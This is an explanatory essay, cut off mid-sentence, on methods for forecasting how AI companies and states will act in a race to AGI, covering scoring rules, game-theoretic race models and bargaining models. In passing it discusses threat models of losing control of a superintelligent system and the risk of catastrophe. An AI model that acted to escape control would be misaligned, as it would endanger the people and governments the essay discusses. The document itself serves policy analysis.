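# Forecasting how rival AI developers and states will act in a capabilities race

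## What is being forecast, and how accuracy is measured

In a capabilities race, AI companies or states compete to build more powerful AI before their rivals do. Many participants describe the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Everyone in such a race has to guess what the others will do next. A company thinking of stopping a training run for safety reasons wants to know whether its competitors would use the time to overtake it. A government about to restrict chip exports wants to know whether the other side will retaliate, bargain or build its own chips. Analysts make these guesses using mathematical models, role-play, lists of past arms races and intuition. Researchers have tested some of these methods by comparing the guesses with what people actually decided.

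### The actors and their decisions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (a US think tank), names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. So company executives, more than officials, make many of the decisions that forecasters care about.

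The two governments that matter most are those of the United States and China. As of May 2025, by Segal's figures, the US had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train large models, and China had 15%. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia choose their customers within limits set by regulators such as the US Commerce Department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These rivals may have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing for other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy focus. A forecaster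 who assumes that every rival wants what OpenAI wants may therefore mispredict what they do.

Three kinds of decision are mainly up to the companies. The first is whether to pause training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic put off training its next model that November. The second is whether to release a finished model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held one back in September 2026 over security concerns. The third is how much staff time and computing power to devote to safety, which outsiders can rarely see in any detail.

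Governments could impose export controls, nationalise a developer, sabotage a rival's developer or sign a treaty. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest from a Washington security think tank, listed China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology among upcoming decisions. On treaties, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies, so a forecaster of AI agreements may have to predict whether companies will sign, as well as states.

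### What AI can do and what people will decide

Much AI forecasting is about capabilities, such as when a model will pass some test or do some job. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He added that just because something is possible doesn't mean anyone will do it, or do it at scale. For example, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would have a more persistent model by September 2026 but been wrong about the release date, because the company waited after its researchers raised concerns.

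The two kinds of forecast are connected through what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Suppose no AI system could ever let one state destroy another's nuclear forces in a single strike. A government that feared its rival was close to having such a system might still attack the rival's data centres. To forecast that attack, an analyst would need to know what the government feared, which even a perfect forecast of the technology would not reveal.

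### Seven ways of making the guess

- Game theorists list each side's options, put a value (a payoff) on every outcome and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, as Root (2026) does for the AGI race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.
- Builders of computer bargaining models collect estimates of what each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares, and calculate where the bargaining should end up.
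- In role-play, also known as simulated interaction, people take the parties' roles and act out the conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast.
- In a wargame people play opposing sides while an adjudicator, a person or a system, decides what results from their moves; a tabletop exercise is a simpler version that relies on discussion, like the ones in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, where participants work out what to advise the US president in an AI crisis.
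- Users of historical analogy look for similar past cases and expect the present one to turn out as those did, and in the stricter form, structured analogies, experts also rate how similar each case is.
- Scored human forecasters put probabilities on precisely worded questions, and tournament organisers or prediction markets reward those who turn out to be right.
- Researchers who simulate the actors with language models tell a model to play a leader or a company, describe the situation and record what it chooses.

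All seven are alternatives to unaided judgement, the common practice of thinking about a case without any formal method. Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) cites a 1987 survey of 59 practising forecasters about how their organisations predicted competitors' actions. Of the organisations, 85% used expert opinion, 8% used formal game theory and 7% used role-play.

### Hit rates and chance

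Green used the simplest measure of accuracy, the hit rate, which is the share of forecasts that named the decision actually taken. Participants read about a real past conflict that they were unlikely to recognise, saw a complete list of the decisions that the parties might have taken, and marked the one they thought most likely. Green compared the hit rate with chance, the average score from picking at random, which is 25% with four options. Chance was 33% for one of Green's cases, an investment decision at a steel company, and averaged 27% over all six cases.

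The chance level depends on how many options the question's writer lists. Adding an implausible fourth option to a list of three lowers it from 33% to 25%, though the question is no harder. A hit rate of 40% on 20 forecasts with four options each is only weak evidence of skill, because a person guessing at random will get eight or more right about one time in ten.

Chance is also too weak a benchmark for forecasts about the AI race. A better one is the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If companies paused in two of the last 24 months, anyone who said "no pause" every month would have had a hit rate of 92% without knowing anything about AI, but would have missed both months in which companies paused.

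A hit rate also doesn't measure how confident the forecaster was. One of Green's game theorists gave probabilities instead of picking a single option, and assigned zero probability to the decision the parties actually made. This counts as one miss, the same as when a forecaster hesitates between two options and picks the wrong one.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes account of confidence. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Take the gap between the stated probability and that number, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

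Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is each stated probability and o is each outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Some organisers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no" separately, which doubles every score, so it pays to check which version a publication uses.)

Suppose the question is whether a certain company will announce by 31 March that it has stopped training its most capable model for at least two weeks. Three forecasters answer:

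| Stated probability of a pause | Score if the company pauses | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 5% to look decisive worsens the expected score to about 0.18, and retreating to 50% worsens it to 0.25.

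Rare events also complicate scoring. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) shows that a low score is easier to get on events that are very likely or very unlikely than on uncertain ones. For example, if there are 20 monthly questions about a pause and one pause occurs, a forecaster who says 5% every month scores 0.0475. A second forecaster, who says 30% in the month of the pause and 10% in the others, scores 0.034. The scores differ by only 0.0135, even though only the second forecaster gave a real warning.

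The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* discusses a Brier score of 0.086 from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Someone would get that score by giving a 71% probability to everything that happens and 29% to everything that does not. The 5% rule scores better than the superforecasters only because its questions were easier, so Brier scores are only worth comparing when the forecasters answered the same questions.

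### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario describes one way events could go, while a forecast picks one outcome over the alternatives or gives it a probability, so it can turn out wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, from July 2026, offers "plausible alternative futures" for planning, which nobody can score for accuracy. RAND's exercises likewise start from an invented crisis, which has to be instructive but which the designers need not think likely.

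Readers confuse the two because a detailed story feels probable, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. For example, a scenario of five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have, has about a 17% chance of coming true in full.

The Council also asked more than 350 experts for predictions, and these fall somewhere in between. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how coherent the governance of AI will be in 2035, the average answer was 32. This is a useful record of the experts' pessimism, but it is not a probability, and it is hard to see what event in 2035 would prove it right or wrong. On whether frontier capabilities would be concentrated or widespread, the answers clustered towards both ends of the scale and only 10% fell near the middle, so an average would have matched almost nobody's opinion.

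### "If A pauses, will B?"

A forecast can be unconditional ("Will OpenAI pause by March?") or conditional ("If Anthropic pauses, will OpenAI?"). A company deciding how to act usually needs the conditional kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that allows the company to relax its safeguards if others do.

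An unconditional forecast can obscure how one developer's decision depends on another's. Suppose company A has a 20% chance of pausing, and company B has a 50% chance of pausing if A does and a 5% chance if A does not. The overall chance that B pauses is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. An executive at A who sees only the 14% could conclude that B is unlikely to pause whatever A does, when B is in fact ten times as likely to pause if A does.

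Whether A's pause would *cause* B's is a separate question, since each company might be responding to the same event regardless of what the other does. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) cited an incident involving OpenAI's own AI agents and the company Hugging Face as a sign of growing risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the same incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. An analyst who mistakes a shared response for one company following the other will overestimate what a pause can achieve.

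Conditional forecasts are also awkward to score, because the condition has to be met first. More than 60% of the Council's experts thought that nationalising a frontier lab would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, and 43% thought a binding international treaty would do so. If no government nationalises a lab and no treaty is agreed, neither forecast can be scored.

Some strategies still rest on untested conditional forecasts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The plan's merit depends heavily on how China would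 respond to a pause, and no past case is similar enough to settle that question.

### Why this is a hard subject for forecasters

No race to AGI has yet run from start to finish, so forecasting methods can't be checked against past races the way weather forecasts can be checked against thousands of days. Researchers have tested their methods on much smaller conflicts. Green's six included a nurses' pay dispute, a protest by artists and a dispute over revenue in American football. A method that works on those conflicts may also work on the American and Chinese governments, but that is an extrapolation.

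Secrecy makes forecasts harder both to make and to score. Sarah Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where a rival could at least count missiles. Progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders struggle to assess. Segal adds that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do. Mueller notes that sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations might stay covert, in which case a correct forecast of one would be scored as wrong.

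Only a few people make these decisions, which also means that a quirk of one chief executive or president can fully explain a choice, whereas the quirks of millions of customers choosing a phone largely cancel out.

The people whose actions are being forecast also read the forecasts, and may act differently as a result. Lifland's reply to Amodei appeared the day after Amodei's essay and directly addressed what Anthropic's chief executive had got wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A confident forecast that China will never slow down could help persuade Washington not to try for a slowdown, and the forecast would then look correct although nobody had tested it. A forecast can also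 prevent what it predicts. If a warning of sabotage leads a company to guard its data centres better and the saboteurs give up, the forecaster gets a bad Brier score even though the warning was useful.

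## The case for game theory: predicting choices from incentives

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its forecasts are based on each side's options and payoffs, so the character of Sam Altman or Xi Jinping matters only as far as it affects what he wants.

Game theory deliberately predicts choices from incentives rather than from leaders' personalities. Any one leader may act on a whim, but chief executives and presidents leave office, and their successors inherit the same rivals, investors and fear of coming second. If the pressure to race comes mainly from the situation, putting a cautious person in charge of one company will change less than one might hope.

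Incentives can also explain conduct that looks like hypocrisy. Several heads of AI companies have warned that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions of dollars to build it, so a forecaster who relied only on their warnings would have wrongly expected them to stop. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) describes a model in which firms may prefer a slower race but find it hard to slow down alone, so a firm can sincerely ask for regulation while going as fast as it can.

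A model also shows which changes would alter behaviour. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, predicts that the agreement won't slow the race, because each company still decides how much computing power to devote to more capable models and still gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's model, a binding limit on that computing power would slow the race. Anyone who disagrees can find the assumption they reject and change it, which is hard to do with an expert's hunch.

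### Two countries and one choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single decision. Two identical countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will reach AGI and receive a payoff A. The other receives B, because it can still adopt the technology later.

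If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the shared risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected prize but loses c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating against a restrained rival then adds 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff in each of the four possible outcomes, for a low and a high loss from catastrophe.

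| Outcome | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, rival holds back | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It holds back, rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

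When c is 40, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 60 beats 44. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, since 20 beats −4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. The first name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though any of them can catch a rabbit alone. The technology and the prize are the same in both columns, but when c is 40 the countries believe a catastrophe would harm them more. With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt when c passes 24.

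Countries can revise their decisions, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect smaller returns from the AI they have. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here C is a country's return per round when both hold back, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. With c at 10, the part in square brackets is 14. C must then exceed F by about 1.6 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 14 if the chance is 50%. So a forecaster who accepts the model should expect agreements to become harder to reach as AGI looks closer, unless fear of catastrophe grows too.

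Root starts from a similar game between the United States and China but finds that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. This change is much like raising c in the table.

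### How much safety to give up

Real developers decide how much care to take, not just whether to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models that decision.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

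Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. A team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

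s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, both teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

Surprisingly, giving more information to the two teams that took full precautions raises the chance of disaster. It rises from zero to 33% if each team learns its own capability but not the other's, and to 42% if both capabilities become public.

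When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will win only if its rival is even weaker, so it has little to lose by gambling. When everyone's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. The leader has to be reckless enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by being more reckless, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At maximum enmity, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead takes a 90% risk of disaster. Teams that don't know whether the race is close can't limit their recklessness to the cases where it would help them win. If enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is always at least as safe as either. On this account, a test showing that two companies are almost level should make both less careful.

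### The number of competitors

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise the firm's chance of building AGI first, while those put into safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay AGI's arrival. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

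In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it, a catastrophe costs everyone 100, and competition has pushed the chance of catastrophe up to 60%. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, while a firm that stays out while a rival wins can expect −60. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather do it itself. Dziuda gave UChicago Harris the same explanation, saying that firms outside the race suffer the catastrophe too, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

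Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, extra computing power can make the race safer, because firms have enough to put into both speed and safety. A government that restricted chips without knowing whether the industry was above or below the critical number could increase the danger.

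Other models give different answers, and even the direction of the effect can depend on how the modeller sets up the competition. In Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, additional players make the race *less* reckless. All the players end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless of them alone determines which levels can be equilibria, so a forecaster would learn little from the average company's attitude to risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may rush to release a product when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience.

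The models also differ on what happens when one company slows down by itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, and their response depends on the prize. But if every lab published its discoveries immediately, Gan's labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead by rushing.

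### Racing, pacing and hidden models

Companies watch each other and change course, which a model with a single choice can't represent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of research on controlling AI, advances on its own at a speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the disaster rate may rise the further the firm is above the threshold.

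A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The firms can race at full speed forever or pace, which means keeping level with the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the actual risk, which may be rising.

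| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing cannot last |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing whatever happens is ruled out |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racers advance faster by 1 − g, but each firm's progress reduces the other's profits, so their profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β). If the disaster rate is below that, both firms do better by racing and have no reason to cooperate. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress will hurt the leader either way, so by slowing down the leader gives up the whole (1 − g)α. The leader will slow down only if the disaster rate is greater than that.

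Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard, which they set at 0.9, falls between them. The leader begins at the safety threshold with its rival slightly behind. If the rival would join it in pacing after catching up, the leader does best to slow down and wait. If the rival would race regardless, the leader races immediately, because its payoff is then 0.3448, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the rival catches up.

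Faster safety research favours pacing in this model. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard of 0.3, permanent pacing is impossible if the safety threshold moves at half the firms' top speed. Raising that to 90% lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, and the two firms can pace. A firm has less to gain from outrunning a threshold that moves almost as fast as it does. But if safety starts too far behind, the leader races for ever, even when its rival is willing to pace, because it would lose too much profit by waiting.

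Developers also have internal models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe it. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race in secret for that long, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can't undo.

If the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the profit figures above and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a longest workable lag of about 0.61 in the model's units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. At a moderate hazard, firms therefore need to see each other's progress almost immediately for pacing to last. Fudenberg and Koh suggest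 placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the companies.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns the race is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react if a rival cheats, and the prospect of that reaction discourages cheating. Frontier developers revise their plans all the time, so they are probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though a company that believed it was in the last few weeks of the race might behave more like one of Armstrong's teams.

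### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Much of the argument about AI treaties is over which game best describes the race. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties large enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat, whereas in a stag hunt each side only needs to be sure enough that the other is complying.

The case for treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma rests on how much the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that falling months behind on AGI could mean staying behind permanently, so any arms control deal would be extremely unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash added that AGI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without ever firing them, but people who fear AGI think building it is the same as using it. Ash concluded that countries would keep racing unless they thought the chance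 of doom was "well north of 50%".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both arguments and checks Ash's figure. Let winning with a controllable AI be worth W, losing to a rival's controllable AI −W, and nobody building anything 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides lose d. Call the probability of that q. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qd. When this is positive, each side wants to build even if the other abstains, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is negative, the game is a stag hunt. The switch comes at

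q = W/(W + d)

Ash's 50% threshold is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the game becomes a stag hunt when the probability of doom reaches 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

The formula leaves out how bad it would be to *lose* the race, and the post concludes that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is true, but fear of losing still affects what people will do. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is also ten times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence rises to 81%. The game is still a stag hunt, but two nervous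 governments could easily fail to trust each other that much. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that a treaty would collapse even if he is wrong about the type of game.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions motivating a race to artificial superintelligence also give states reasons to avoid one. Artificial superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. Suppose, as Aschenbrenner does, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that saw it coming would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, and even a controlled system would give a few people in that country enough power to end democracy. A rational state that believed all this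 would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if it expected others to.

The argument is strongest against people who accept the military premise. A government that expects AI to bring steady economic growth and no sudden advantage has less to fear from a rival's project and less reason to join an all-out race. Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on inspections working. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in their essay on arms control, think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. If they are right, two countries could agree that the race was a stag hunt and still have no way to reassure each other.

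*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the loss from a shared catastrophe cancels out of the calculation that determines when each side moves. The table for two countries shows how this can happen. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too brings a gain of 24 whether c is 10, 40 or 4,000, because the country suffers the loss c either way. Fear of catastrophe restrains a country only if it thinks its rival might hold back.

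Fudenberg and Koh get a different result at high risk, where the leader slows down even if its rival never will. In their model, the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for a while, including itself. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, one accelerating country is enough to create the full risk, whatever the other does. To predict whether a frightened company will stop alone, a forecaster should therefore ask whether stopping would reduce the danger or only change who causes it. The answer may depend on the company's position, since a developer six months ahead of everyone else can lower the risk by waiting, while one in third place mostly can't.

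### Nobody can look up the payoffs

All of these predictions depend on numbers that modellers have to guess, and even Gan's model, the most detailed, involves a lot of guessing. It follows three labs through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the labs race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

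The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, however. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and then adjusted the labs' eagerness to win until they chose that share, so the model can't be evidence that labs will race at that speed. The model adds the comparison with the common limit, which also depends on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no amount of eagerness to win makes the assumed behaviour an equilibrium.

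Asking leaders for their payoffs doesn't solve the problem, because an executive has reasons to exaggerate the danger to regulators and play it down to investors. The decision-maker's payoffs may also differ from those of the company or country. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a leader might hope fast progress would save them from dying of old age, which could make winning worth far more to that person than to the public. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. In their model, that would shrink the gap between A and B and weaken the reason to accelerate.

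If two countries are both accelerating, their behaviour doesn't show which column of the table applies. Both would accelerate in the low-cost column, where accelerating is best whatever the other does, and also in the high-cost column if each expects the other to accelerate. But the forecast changes if somebody offers reliable inspections, because each country would still gain by accelerating in the low-cost case, while both might stop in the high-cost case.

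### When several outcomes fit the same incentives

Even a forecaster who knows the payoffs exactly may not be able to predict the outcome, because in a stag hunt mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. In the example with A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 24/c. That threshold is 96% when c is 25, 60% when c is 40, and 24% when c is 100.

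*Against racing to AGI* advises readers to pay attention to the order of the payoffs and not to put much weight on the numbers. The order is enough to identify the game, but the numbers matter for forecasting, because the three cases just given all have the same order, yet restraint is far more plausible in the last than in the first.

Repeating the game adds still more equilibria. Abraham and colleagues cite the folk theorem, by which players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma by threatening to punish anyone who defects. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. In part of their middle range, Fudenberg and Koh found an equilibrium that few forecasters would think of, in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

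A forecaster then has to predict what each side expects of the other, using evidence outside the game-theoretic model such as past promises, private contacts between executives or the reaction to a rival's last move. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could be a first step towards pacing, but a leader might also pause briefly and then resume racing.

Game theory gives its firmest forecast when developers see little danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that both start at the safety threshold will race forever in every equilibrium, including those in which they can threaten and punish each other. If those conditions hold, a forecaster who is confident that executives privately think the risk is small can predict a race without knowing anything else about them. If the executives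 think the risk is moderate, the model is consistent with either racing or holding back.

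## Computer models of political bargaining and their claimed accuracy

The game-theory models of the AI race treat each country or company as one player with a few options. Many political decisions involve a dozen parties who want slightly different things and haggle until most of them can live with the result. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed a computer model for such cases from 1980 onwards, usually called the expected-utility model. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, is a different person.)

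The model forecasts particular decisions. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita used it to predict that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics after Ayatollah Khomeini, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani became president.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that experts on a country know many facts but have no special training in turning them into predictions. He therefore asks them only what each party wants, how powerful it is and how much it cares, and uses a computer model to predict the outcome. Ten parties can challenge each other in 90 ways, counting A against B and B against A separately, which is more than anyone can keep track of unaided.

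### Three numbers for each party

The analyst first puts the possible decisions on a line. Suppose a government is deciding how strictly to license AI models, where 0 means no licences and 100 means that every model needs one. Experts then estimate three things for each party:

- its position, meaning what it is currently asking for, which may differ from what it secretly wants
- its influence, meaning how far it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could
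- its salience, meaning how high a priority the issue is for it

Influence multiplied by salience gives the party's weight. Here are five invented parties:

| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | 10 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Frontier developer | 20 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Commerce ministry | 40 | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Security agency | 80 | 70 | 80% | 56 |
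| Safety campaign | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The weights add up to 231. The weighted median is the position at which the weights, added up from the laxest position, first reach half the total, 115.5. The supplier and the developer together have 110, and the ministry brings the sum to 155, so the weighted median is the ministry's position, 40. No other position could beat it in a weighted vote, because the parties that want 40 or more outweigh those that want less by 121 to 110, and the parties that want 40 or less outweigh those that want more by 155 to 76.

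The weighted mean is the sum of each position times its weight, divided by the total weight. Here it is 10,180/231, or about 44. If the safety campaign cut its demand from 100 to 60, the weighted mean would fall to about 41, but the median would stay at 40.

The median can jump, however. If the experts had put the chip supplier's salience at 70% instead of 50%, the supplier and the developer would have had just over half the total weight. The median would have fallen from 40 to 20, and the mean only from 44 to 42.

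### Challenges and concessions

The weighted median is the model's starting point. The program then goes through every pair of parties and calculates whether A would gain by challenging B, which means pressing B to adopt A's position. The value to A of a challenge is

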